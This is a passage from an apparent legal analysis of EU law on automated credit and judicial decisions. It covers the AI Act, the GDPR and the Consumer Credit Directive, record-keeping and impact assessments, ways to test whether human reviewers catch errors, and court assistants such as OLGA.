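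Article 86 is also hard to apply to credit agencies, because it gives a right against a deployer that takes the decision. In one of its draft examples, the European Commission treats an agency as the deployer of a scoring system, but a separate lender uses the scores to decide. Each could again claim that the other is responsible. A court could solve this by treating the score as the agency's decision, as the Court of Justice did in the SCHUFA case. It could also find that a lender that requests scores from the system is using it, and is therefore a deployer too.

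Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but it covers little until the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027. Even then, a bank that keeps its 2025 scoring system unchanged would seem to owe no explanation under Article 86, because the exception for older systems in Article 111(2) applies to the whole Act, not just Chapter III.

Under Article 86(3), the right also applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Another EU law now provides it for most consumer loans.

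### The Consumer Credit Directive

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 replaces the EU's previous rules on consumer credit, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Like the Platform Work Directive, it binds companies through national law.

Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. The word "solely" does not appear, so the right applies in all three modes. The car buyer has it whether the system refuses her within seconds or an officer reads her file with the 11 per cent figure beside it.

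The directive defines human intervention as three rights. The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. The lender must tell consumers about these rights, and if it refuses credit, it must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

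A review does not entitle anyone to a loan. The same article allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to repay. An officer therefore can't ignore the 11 per cent out of sympathy for the car buyer, but she can correct an error in the payment history or take account of a new employment contract that was missing from the system's data.

The directive puts the duty to explain on the lender, even when an agency produces the score. A lender may not know the logic behind a score it has bought, which is the same problem the Court identified in the SCHUFA case. Lenders will probably need contracts that require agencies to supply that logic.

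Lenders may object that the right is too broad, since "automated processing" can include a simple spreadsheet. The work it creates depends on how many people use it. If a lender refuses 10,000 applications a month, 3 per cent of those applicants ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the reviews take 150 hours a month, or about one full-time job.

The three rights compare as follows.

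| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of automation | The decision is solely automated, or the lender draws strongly on an agency's score | A deployer bases its decision on the output of a high-risk system | The assessment involves automated processing |
| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer | The lender |
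| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, with the logic, risks and effects of the processing |
| Human review | Under Article 22(3), for decisions based on a contract or consent | No | Yes |
| In practice from | May 2018 | 2 December 2027 | 20 November 2026, through national law |

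The directive would not help CK, because its definition of credit excludes ordinary contracts for continuing services that the customer pays for in instalments. Article 86 could help someone in her position after December 2027, because the AI Act's entry on credit covers scores that determine access to telecommunications.

### Why credit scoring is on the AI Act's list

Recital 58 of the Act gives two reasons for listing credit scoring. A score can determine whether someone has access to money, housing, electricity or a phone, and a scoring system can discriminate, for instance by repeating old patterns of unfair treatment based on ethnic origin, gender, age or disability. A model that isn't given an applicant's ethnic origin might still lower her score because she lives in a district where banks used to refuse most loans.

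In its draft guidelines, the European Commission defines creditworthiness as a person's ability and willingness to meet their payment obligations. The draft also places several limits on point 5(b) of Annex III, the entry on credit. Some of these limits are hard to justify by the reasons in the recital.

**Pricing.** Point 5(b) covers a system that both assesses creditworthiness and sets the price, but not one that only sets interest rates, even if it uses data from a credit assessment. A high interest rate can still exclude people. The €12,000 car loan, repaid monthly over four years, costs about €287 a month at 7 per cent interest and €359 at 19 per cent. Over the whole term, the difference is more than €3,400. An applicant with €300 a month to spare would have to decline the second offer. The separate system that assessed her creditworthiness would still be high-risk, so the omission of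 pricing-only systems from point 5(b) matters most for errors and biases that arise in the pricing.

A system whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, such as a tool that looks for forged payslips, is exempt even if the lender uses its output in a credit assessment. Article 22 of the GDPR has no equivalent exemption, although national law can authorise automated decisions to prevent fraud. If a bank refuses almost everyone whom an outside firm's tool flags, the flag could itself count as an automated decision under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case.

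Point 5(b) concerns natural persons, so it doesn't cover systems that assess only companies. The Commission also excludes the assessment of an owner who backs her company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The owner might dispute that reasoning, since she could lose her house if the company fails.

The draft is less clear about sole traders. It counts them as natural persons, but says a system does not evaluate a natural person when it scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. This distinction makes little difference to a self-employed plumber, because he owes the business's debts personally and a refusal affects him in the same way whichever data the system used.

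The draft excludes systems intended solely for credit it considers non-essential, such as holiday loans, premium credit cards and borrowing to trade in securities. The provider must show that the system has no other intended use. A system that scores applicants for both holiday loans and mortgages is high-risk.

Some tools used in lending are also exempt, including software that values a house offered as collateral and an assistant that helps people complete the application form. The assistant may tell applicants how an answer could affect their chances, as long as it plays no part in the assessment.

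### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission has proposed rewording Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a separate bill from the one that changed the AI Act's dates. The new wording would replace the "right not to be subject" to a solely automated decision with a rule that allows such decisions only in the three existing cases.

*Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. That criticism seems overstated as far as structure goes, because a rule that allows something "only" in three cases still forbids it in all others. The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a bank that refuses loans automatically has to explain why a less intrusive method, such as review by an officer, would not be enough. Under the proposal, the fact that an officer could make the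 decision would no longer count against the bank.

Member state governments have moved towards a compromise. The first Council draft appeared to drop the changes, as EDRi noted, but part of the idea returned in April. According to *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, the second draft kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions in Article 22. Under recital 38, however, an automated decision could count as "necessary" even if a human could also make it. A recital has less force than an article, but courts would probably use this one to interpret "necessary", so a bank might gain almost as much from it as from a change to the article.

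The presidency also took account of a joint opinion from the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor. White reports that the two bodies objected to a different part of the bill, the narrower definition of personal data, which the Council has also rejected.

A Council vote planned for 29 June did not take place because of disagreement about the bill, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Council agreed its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). That position may treat Article 22 differently from the April text, which was a working draft.

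The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position. The privacy organisation noyb counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on the GDPR and online privacy for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027.

Even if the Commission's wording becomes law, it would not affect the right to human intervention in the Consumer Credit Directive. A bank could more easily justify refusing the car buyer automatically, but she could still ask a person to review the refusal.

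## The records a bank keeps for advisory, human-in-the-loop and automated loan decisions

A bank can explain or review a refusal only if it knows what its scoring system calculated and what its staff did with the result. Suppose the bank that refused the car buyer replaces its scoring system in January 2028. The new system has a new design, so the exception for older systems doesn't apply, and the bank puts together a file before the first application arrives. Most of the file is the same in all three modes.

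| Document | Who produces it | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | The provider | AI Act, Article 13 |
| List of overseers and their powers | The bank | AI Act, Article 26(2), which requires the bank to assign overseers but not to write a list |
| System logs | The system, automatically | AI Act, Articles 12 and 26(6) |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | The bank | GDPR, Article 35 |
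| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | The bank | AI Act, Article 27 |
| Assessment of any exempt tool | The tool's provider | AI Act, Article 6(4) |

### Instructions for use and the list of overseers

The provider's instructions must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, and the human oversight measures. Where relevant, they must also explain how the bank can collect, store and interpret the logs. The bank has to follow these instructions, so it should read them before it chooses a mode. It should also keep a dated copy of every version, because if an applicant challenges a 2028 refusal in 2030, the bank will need the instructions that applied in 2028.

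The bank must assign qualified overseers, and without a written list of them it would struggle to prove that it had done so. A useful entry gives an officer's name, the date of her training, her working hours and her deputy, and states that she may reverse the refusal of a loan of up to €50,000 without asking a manager. An entry that says only "Credit Risk Department" is poor because it doesn't identify anyone. The bank should also keep old versions of the list, since an officer may not always have had the powers she has now.

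### System logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include, among other things, the people who verified a match. Providers of credit-scoring systems have more freedom, so one might log only the application number, the time and the score, while another also logs the input data, the model version and the limit that applied.

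Article 26(6) requires the bank to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. If the scoring system runs on the provider's servers, the bank may control very little of the log. The provider must also keep the logs it controls, but the bank should make sure its contract gives it access to them.

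Keeping records for six months is often too short for loans. An applicant refused in January may complain in September, when the bank might already have deleted the record it needs to explain the decision. However, the GDPR forbids the bank to keep personal data for longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to keep each decision's record for as long as the applicant could bring a claim under national law, and to delete bulky technical data earlier.

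### What financial services law replaces

Banks already have to follow internal governance rules under EU financial services law. Under Article 26(5), a bank that complies with those rules is treated as having fulfilled its duty to monitor the AI system. Article 26(6) lets it keep the system's logs as part of the documentation it already maintains under that law. The bank can therefore assign the monitoring to its existing risk and model-validation teams and store the logs with its other credit records.

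The rest of Article 26 still applies, including the duties to follow the instructions, assign overseers and inform applicants. The bank probably also still has to suspend a system that may present a risk and report serious incidents, because the special rule refers only to "the monitoring obligation", even though these duties are in the same paragraph. It is less clear whether the six-month minimum applies to a bank's logs, because the rule for financial institutions gives no period. A bank can avoid this question by keeping its logs for at least six months.

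This arrangement saves the bank from monitoring the same model twice, but the two kinds of monitoring have different aims. Governance rules for banks are largely meant to keep them financially sound, so a validation team mainly checks whether the people who received loans repaid them, and learns much less about the people the bank refused. If the system wrongly rejects 200 reliable applicants a year, the bank loses some interest income but remains just as financially sound. Someone therefore has to review the refusals, and the two impact assessments are the best place to assign that task.

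### The data protection impact assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written assessment that a controller makes before processing personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. Article 35 of the GDPR specifically requires one for a systematic and extensive evaluation of people through automated processing, if decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are based on it. The article doesn't require the processing to be *solely* automated, so the bank needs a DPIA in all three modes, both now and in 2028.

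The DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people and set out measures against them. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from the Catalan data protection officers' network DPD en xarxa, has separate headings for the legal basis, data minimisation, accuracy, the opinion of the people concerned and the controls that protect rights such as access and rectification.

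Under the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines, a controller should also record how far people are involved in a decision, and at what stage. The bank should therefore state in the DPIA whether its system is advisory, human-in-the-loop or fully automated. The entry should be more specific than "human review takes place". The bank could write that the system proposes refusals, that an officer opens the payslips and bank statements before approving a refusal, and that the work plan allows 15 minutes per file.

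Article 26(9) of the AI Act requires the bank, where applicable, to use the provider's instructions when preparing the DPIA. For example, if the instructions warn that the system is less accurate for people with less than two years of credit history, the bank should consider how this could affect young applicants and recent arrivals from abroad. If a high risk remains despite its measures, the bank must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data.

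### Who needs a fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act adds a second assessment for certain deployers of Annex III systems. Under Article 27(1), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, two groups must carry out a FRIA:

- public bodies, and private entities that provide public services, for any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure; and
- all deployers of systems for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

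The bank belongs to the second group, so it needs a FRIA for its scoring system in every mode, but normally not for the software it uses to rank job applicants. The furniture retailer doesn't need one for its ranking tool either. The duty doesn't depend on size, so a small town that uses such a tool to fill a job in its library needs a FRIA, even though a private employer with 50,000 employees doesn't. It is less clear whether a private care home needs one, because recital 96 of the Act mentions healthcare and social services as public services that private entities may provide.

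Whether a hospital needs a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) depends on the system as well as the hospital's owner. Article 27 covers only systems in Annex III, so even a public hospital needs no FRIA for a diagnostic system that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. It does need one for a system that ranks emergency patients or applicants for nursing jobs. A private hospital that treats patients for the public health service probably has the same duties, but a cosmetic surgery clinic whose patients all pay for themselves probably doesn't.

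A private employer's ranking tool can do as much harm as a public employer's, yet only the public employer has to assess it under Article 27. The private employer will usually still need a DPIA, which also covers risks to people's rights, and it can carry out a FRIA voluntarily. Sirpa Rautio, director of the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), calls assessing such risks "good practice and good for business".

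### The six elements of the assessment

Article 27(1) sets out six elements. The table gives short, invented entries for the bank in human-in-the-loop mode.

| Point | What the bank must cover | The bank's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The processes in which it will use the system | Online applications for consumer loans; an officer approves or rejects each proposed refusal |
| (b) | The period and frequency of use | Every working day from January 2028; about 10,000 applications a month |
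| (c) | The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants, especially those with a short credit history |
| (d) | Specific risks of harm to them, considering the provider's information | Wrong refusals of recent arrivals, for whom the system has little data |
| (e) | How it carries out human oversight, according to the instructions | Named officers with 15 minutes per file and the power to reverse; a separate monthly check of refusals |
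| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | Stop proposing refusals for the affected group, re-examine earlier ones, and give complaints to a different officer |

Article 27 doesn't prescribe a method for rating the risks under point (d). *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes one that the Commission offers to EU-funded AI researchers. It uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numeric scores and no averaging across rights. A bank could usefully adopt the rule against averaging. If its system creates a very serious risk of discrimination and a trivial risk to privacy, an average would show a moderate risk and hide the serious one. The method is only a suggestion, however. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note giving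 ethics advice to such researchers, states that it is not official EU guidance.

The bank must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on its own earlier assessments or the provider's. But a provider can't know how long this bank's officers spend on a file or who handles its complaints, so the bank will have to write much of points (a), (e) and (f) itself.

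A bank that changes modes must update any part of its assessment that is out of date, under Article 27(2). If it starts sending refusals automatically in June, for example, its entries under (a) and (e) are no longer true. Article 27 doesn't expressly require the bank to notify the authority again after an update, but a cautious bank would do so, because the authority's copy would otherwise still describe a human approval step that the bank has dropped.

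### The Commission's draft template

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, presents a questionnaire for carrying out the assessment. The AI Office, the Commission's AI department, developed it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Once the template is final, every deployer with a duty under Article 27 will have to use it. An accompanying notice gives guidance on who needs an assessment, when to make it, and how it relates to the provider's duties.

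The questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), so human oversight comes under point (e). Point (e) requires a description of how the deployer implements oversight measures "according to the instructions for use". It doesn't require proof that they work, and there could hardly be any before first use. This is a weakness, because the court in Amsterdam didn't accept Uber's description of its procedure as enough. The bank could reduce the problem by stating in advance what it will measure, such as the share of deliberate test errors that its officers catch, and adding the results when it updates the assessment.

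After the assessment, the bank notifies the market surveillance authority of the results and submits the completed template. Article 27 doesn't require the bank to wait for approval. The Commission plans an automated version of the template on its AI Act information platform.

The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. The template's questions may therefore change before the bank in the example has to answer them.

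Since July 2026, Article 27(4) has let a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its DPIA in the FRIA, or copy them into it. The template has to allow for this where relevant. The earlier wording said only that the FRIA should "complement" the DPIA. The bank can now describe its credit data once and refer to that description, but it still has to check that the FRIA covers all six elements.

The penalties for a missing FRIA and a missing DPIA also differ. Article 99(4) of the AI Act provides for large fines on deployers that breach Article 26 but doesn't list Article 27, so the fine for a missing FRIA depends on national rules. For a missing DPIA, the GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

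### The assessment for an exempt tool

The bank also buys a tool that sorts applicants' documents into folders for payslips, bank statements and identity papers. The tool's provider considers it exempt from the high-risk class because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Under Article 6(4), the provider must document that assessment before putting the tool on the market and give the documentation to national authorities on request.

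The bank has no duty to write this document and no right under Article 6(4) to see it, so it should ask for a copy before signing the contract. A useful assessment would identify the condition the provider relies on, describe what the tool does with the documents, and explain why this involves no profiling. A claim that the tool is low-risk because an officer checks the result would be a warning sign, since the Commission doesn't accept human involvement as a reason for exemption.

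The bank then files the assessment with a short note on how it uses the tool. If the bank later connects the tool to the scoring system, or asks the provider to add a mark for "unreliable" payslips, the assessment may no longer describe the system the bank is using. If the bank's own programmers build the sorting tool, the bank is the provider and must write the assessment itself.

### What to record in each mode

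The AI Act doesn't prescribe a different record for each mode. But the GDPR requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a bank that claims its officers make the decisions needs evidence that they do.

| Mode | What the law requires the bank to be able to show | What it should also record as good practice |
|---|---|---|
| All three | The logs under its control, the two impact assessments, and that it informed applicants | The versions of the model and the instructions used for each decision |
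| Advisory | That an officer, and not the score, made the decision | The output the officer saw, and the officer's own reasons |
| Human-in-the-loop | That the approval involved a real review | Who approved, when, the time spent, the documents opened, and any changes made |
| Automated | A valid exception under Article 22, and a way to obtain human intervention where Article 22(3) requires it | What triggered each human check, every intervention and its timing, and each reversal with its reason |

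These records must also allow the bank to give applicants the explanations they are legally entitled to. The Consumer Credit Directive separately requires lenders to document their procedures for assessing creditworthiness and the information they use.

In advisory mode, the most valuable record is the officer's own reason, one that the system could not have written. For the car buyer, the officer might note: "Employment gap was parental leave. New contract is permanent. Existing debts still take 45 per cent of her income." If every note is "score too high", the bank has good evidence that its officers add nothing to the system's assessment. It would also help to record whether the officer wrote a first view before seeing the score, if the software allows this.

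How long a file stays open is an unreliable measure of how carefully the officer reviewed it. A file can stay open for fifteen minutes while the officer is at lunch, and two minutes may be enough if the applicant has obviously entered a monthly salary as an annual one. Time is more informative when the bank also records which documents the officer opened. These records are data about the bank's employees, whose privacy the GDPR protects too.

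In automated mode, the main difficulty is that most cases generate no human record. When an officer does review a case, the bank therefore has to record why. A reversal after an applicant's complaint suggests that the bank's own checks missed the case, while one after a dashboard alert suggests that they worked. Nobody can tell these apart if the log records only that the decision was reversed.

### Why a complete log may prove little

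Suppose the bank uses the system in human-in-the-loop mode and keeps a log that nobody can alter. One entry records that at 14:02:11 the system proposed refusing application 58213, and at 14:02:19 user 4471 approved the refusal. Both times are correct, and the log is complete.

An authority can't tell from the entry whether a person could have prevented this refusal. User 4471 may have been a trainee who could approve refusals but not reject them. "Approved" may also mean that a script approved everything in the queue under that user's account.

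Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, develops this point into a general criterion for yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether a human was able to intervene. To answer such a question, a record must label events so that a reader can match them to the relevant legal category, and it must contain the relationship between events on which the answer depends. Here, the label would show that "approved" means a decision by an authorised reviewer. The record would also have to link the approval to that reviewer's powers at 14:02 and to the time when the letter left the bank.

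A longer log doesn't help if it lacks these elements. Even a record of every mouse movement wouldn't show the bank whether user 4471 had the power to say no. Janssen predicts that more logs of the same kind will bring diminishing returns, and concludes that a bank could satisfy part of the recording duty in Article 12 without being able to show effective oversight under Article 14. Janssen doesn't claim that Article 12 requires the extra information.

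Meeting the criterion is necessary but not sufficient, because a well-labelled record can still be false and an officer with every necessary power may still approve refusals without thinking. The criterion is also untested. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer such questions from increasingly detailed records, but has reported no results.

Janssen accepts that the criterion would be trivial if companies' records already contained the labels and relationships. Many banks probably have the data needed to produce them, because their access systems record who had which powers and when. These banks mostly need to link those records to the scoring log before either system deletes its part. Setting up that link in January 2028 takes much less work than reconstructing it for a court in 2030.

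### What twelve reversals show

Janssen's criterion doesn't cover whether officers generally pay attention, which is a statistical question. Banks often cite their reversal rate as evidence of whether they do. Suppose the bank has moved to automated mode. In one month the system decides 10,000 applications, and officers review 800 of those decisions and reverse 12. The reversal rate is 12 out of 800, or 1.5 per cent.

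As with the fraud accusations against drivers, a low rate fits both accurate software and inattentive reviewers. If officers reverse only decisions that are wrong, the reversal rate is the error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch:

*reversal rate = error rate × catch rate*

Many combinations give the same 1.5 per cent.

| Wrong decisions among the 800 | Share the officers catch | Reversals | Wrong decisions that remain |
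|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (1.5%) | 100% | 12 | 0 |
| 24 (3%) | 50% | 12 | 12 |
| 120 (15%) | 10% | 12 | 108 |

Nobody will ever know whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the bank can instead count a decision as wrong if it relied on incorrect data or broke the bank's own lending policy. Officers can also introduce errors by reversing correct decisions. If the system made no mistakes and the officers overruled it 12 times for bad reasons, the rate would again be 1.5 per cent.

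The bank may also learn little about the other 9,200 cases from those reviewed. If it chose the 800 at random and the officers caught every error, it should expect about 138 wrong decisions among the unreviewed cases (1.5 per cent of 9,200). On the figures in the last row of the table, it should expect 1,380. If a dashboard flagged the 800 as doubtful, neither estimate is reliable, since the remaining cases are probably easier. The bank therefore needs to record how it selected cases for review.

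To tell whether the system is accurate or the officers are inattentive, the bank has to measure directly what share of the system's errors the officers catch. The AI Act doesn't expressly require this, but the bank can do it in two practical ways.

#### Planted errors

The bank can add 50 fictional applications to the officers' queue, each with a decision the bank knows is wrong. For example, the system might have refused an applicant because it read a monthly salary of €3,100 as €1,300, while the payslip in the file shows the correct amount.

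If the officers catch 46 of the 50, their catch rate is about 92 per cent, and the 12 real reversals suggest that the 800 decisions contained about 13 errors, of which the officers missed about one. If they catch only 5, their catch rate is about 10 per cent, and the 12 reversals suggest about 120 errors, of which they missed about 108.

Fifty cases give only a rough estimate. With 5 caught out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 21 per cent, so the number of real errors could be below 60 or above 270. But fifty cases are easily enough to distinguish such officers from those who caught 46.

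The result also depends on which errors the bank plants. Officers who catch an obvious error, such as a missing zero in a salary, may still overlook an old debt that belongs to someone with the same name. The bank should include both kinds, as well as loans that the system should have refused. It must mark the test cases in the log, out of officers' sight, so that the tests don't distort the real figures. It should tell staff that tests take place, but not when, and check whether national law requires it to consult the works council.

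#### Blind second reviews

The other method uses real cases. The officers confirmed 788 of the 800 decisions. The bank picks 100 of the confirmed cases at random and gives each application to a second officer, who decides it without seeing the score, the system's decision or the first officer's view.

Two careful officers will sometimes disagree even when neither has made a mistake. Suppose this happens in 4 per cent of cases. If the first officers caught all the errors, the second reviews should produce about 4 disagreements per 100 cases. If 108 errors remain among the 788 confirmed decisions, they should produce about 17 per 100. A third person can then decide who was right in each disagreement.

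The second officer needs the applicant's original documents. If he sees only the figures the system extracted, he will repeat any extraction error, such as a wrong salary, and his agreement won't be evidence that the decision is right. Agreement is also weak evidence if the bank trained the system on its officers' past decisions, because the system may have learned their prejudices. For example, a second officer who distrusts applicants from one district won't object when the system refuses them.

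At 20 minutes a file, 100 blind reviews take just over 33 hours. Planted errors take less of the officers' time, but they only test for mistakes the bank has already thought of. Blind reviews can also uncover unexpected mistakes, such as a system that treats a payment holiday agreed with another lender as a missed payment.

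## Decision-support systems in courts

The AI Act places much the same duties on a court's AI systems as on a bank's, if the court's systems fall under point 8(a) of Annex III. However, a bank can tell its loan officers how to decide, test them with planted errors and replace those who miss too many, while a justice ministry can't do this with judges because they must be independent of the government.

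Point 8(a) describes systems that assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law "and" in applying the law to the facts. In paragraph 418 of its draft guidelines, the European Commission reads the two activities as alternatives, so a system that assists with either is covered. The system doesn't have to recommend an outcome. For example, a system that tells a judge that a tenant's arrears meet the legal condition for ending the lease is helping to apply the law to the facts, even if it doesn't suggest whether to order an eviction.

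### Whose systems count

The draft counts courts and tribunals as judicial authorities, but not court administrators, data protection authorities or competition authorities. An outside expert can also act on a court's behalf. For example, an AI system intended to help a court-appointed engineer find out why a balcony collapsed may fall under point 8(a), but a system for an engineer hired by the builder does not.

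Lawyers' own tools are outside point 8(a) too, because lawyers act for their clients. The same research tool could therefore be high-risk when a provider sells it to judges but not when it sells it to law firms. This distinction makes sense because the other side can attack a bad argument in a lawyer's pleading but may never learn that the judge's software overlooked a precedent.

Point 8(a) also covers similar systems used in alternative dispute resolution, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. This usually includes arbitration, but it excludes mediation that ends in a non-binding agreement.

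### The Commission's examples

The table summarises the main examples in the draft.

| System | Class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment from the facts, submissions and case law | High-risk | |
| Drafts small-claims decisions or orders to pay undisputed debts | High-risk | |
| Analyses the facts of a case, selects precedents and suggests how they apply | High-risk | Searching only by keyword or area of law: not high-risk |
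| Transcribes hearings | Not high-risk | Selecting or summarising the key arguments: possibly high-risk |
| Assigns cases by judges' specialisation, workload and holidays | Not high-risk | Assessing whether the court has jurisdiction: possibly high-risk |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt | Recommending whether a claim is admissible: high-risk |
| Checks a judge's finished draft for facts it doesn't address | Exempt | Suggesting how to resolve them: probably high-risk |

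The distinction between searching for precedents and selecting them is becoming hard to apply. The Commission also exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises the results. A judge could type the facts of a case into that database and receive much the same help as from the high-risk tool, so the two products may differ mainly in how their providers describe them.

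The Commission classifies transcription software, like translation software, by its purpose rather than the harm an error could cause, though it accepts that errors may affect fundamental rights.

The AI Act's treatment of case assignment is more doubtful. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites evidence that judges' attitudes affect how severely they sentence. The choice of judge can therefore influence the result, even if the software assigns cases only by workload and holidays. National law may provide the missing protection. In Germany, for example, Article 101 of the constitution guarantees everyone their lawful judge, which requires courts to set their case-assignment rules in advance.

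### OLGA, an assistant for mass claims

The Higher Regional Court of Stuttgart launched OLGA (German abbreviation for "Higher Regional Court Assistant") in 2022 with the state's justice ministry and IBM. Thousands of car buyers were suing manufacturers over software that reduced diesel emissions during official tests but not on the road. Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, reports that more than 13,000 appeals in these cases were pending before four specialised panels of judges in 2023. Appeal documents could exceed 180 pages, but the panels needed only certain facts to sort the cases, such as the engine type, the emissions standard and whether the manufacturer had recalled the car.

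IBM's *KI basierte Massenverarbeitung in der Justiz* (2024) reports that the panels had already written standard notices for each category of case, but matching appeals to them by hand took a lot of time. OLGA reads the first judgment, the grounds of appeal and the response, extracts the facts and groups similar cases. The judges define the facts and the categories, can open the passage each fact came from, and decide what to do when OLGA finds contradictory information. If a panel wants to reject an appeal without a hearing, OLGA inserts details such as the price and mileage into a template.

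OLGA gained a larger role after June 2023, when Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that buyers could claim between 5 and 15 per cent of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. A buyer may still receive nothing if the value of her use of the car, plus its remaining value, exceeds what she paid. The court using OLGA therefore had it look up the remaining value in a commercial database, apply the judges' formula and flag cases in which the buyer had no loss left to compensate.

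Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 for a car, has had €19,000 worth of use from it and could still sell it for €12,500. The use and resale value total €31,500, which is more than she paid, so she receives nothing. But if the database overstates the resale value by €2,000, the correct total is €29,500 and she should receive €500. A judge who checks only the arithmetic won't notice the mistake.

Spoenle stresses that the judges always decide, and describes OLGA as a human-in-the-loop system. In this report's terms, OLGA is advisory when it extracts facts and closer to human-in-the-loop when it fills in a rejection that needs only the judges' approval. German law requires the panel to be unanimous before it rejects an appeal in this way. As with the two reviewers in the Lisbon example, however, this requirement adds little protection if all three judges rely on the same wrong figure.

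Fewer than 5,000 of the more than 28,000 appeals remained in autumn 2025. Spoenle gives OLGA part of the credit, which is plausible, but the 2023 ruling had also settled the main legal question. Without figures from a similar court that didn't use OLGA, nobody can tell how much of the reduction it caused.

### How the draft would classify OLGA

One of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles OLGA, is a system for repetitive cases that (i) extracts facts and groups similar claims, (ii) searches earlier decisions for patterns of reasoning, and (iii) suggests outcomes and matching text for the new decision. The first function alone could be exempt as preparatory work, but the Commission classes the whole system as high-risk because its combined outputs may materially influence the decision.

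OLGA could probably qualify for the exemption if it only extracted facts and sorted appeals. The damage calculation makes qualifying much harder, because it applies a legal rule to the facts of one buyer's case. The judges wrote the formula, but the Commission would probably still regard the result as assistance in applying the law.

Frankfurt has tested a similar system called Frauke. According to a document of the Landtag Nordrhein-Westfalen, a German state parliament, it analyses pleadings, extracts data and can suggest blocks of text for judgments. Its risk classification may depend on whether the judge decides the case before or after seeing the suggested text. If the judge first decides that an airline must pay a passenger €250 and Frauke then supplies the standard paragraphs, it has less influence than if it proposes the paragraphs first. Even in the first case, the exemption for improving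 finished work wouldn't clearly apply, because choosing the reasons for a judgment is part of the judge's task.

Public authorities already use OLGA, so its provider and the courts have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly. The justice ministry, which had the system developed, should find out well before then whether it is the provider.

### Independence and a fair trial

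The Commission links point 8(a) to judicial independence, the right to an effective remedy and the right to a fair trial. People who object to a court's decision can only appeal to another court until no appeal remains, whereas people refused by a bank can try another bank or go to court.

Judicial independence affects who may design and monitor the system. The Stuttgart judges chose OLGA's categories and formulas themselves. If the ministry had chosen them, the government could have influenced thousands of judgments without giving any judge an instruction. Similarly, if a court president monitors how often each judge departs from OLGA's result, judges who hope for promotion have a reason to agree with it. It would be safer to publish figures only for the whole court, or to let the judges run the checks.

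The right to a fair trial also requires that the parties can respond to the material a court relies on. The car buyer needs to see the €12,500 figure and where it came from. OLGA could make this easier, because the court can send the calculation to the parties before a hearing and invite them to settle.

### Must a human make the final decision?

Under recital 61 of the Act, AI may support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The recitals on employment and credit contain no such sentence.

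In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court of Justice held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Recital 61 could therefore guide a court on what effective oversight under Article 14 means for a judge, but no article of the Act expressly forbids an automated judgment.

Other laws provide firmer grounds than the AI Act for leaving judicial decisions to human judges. Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal, and Article 92 of the German constitution entrusts judicial power to judges. Spoenle considers it highly questionable for a machine to take over a judge's functions under Article 92, among other provisions.

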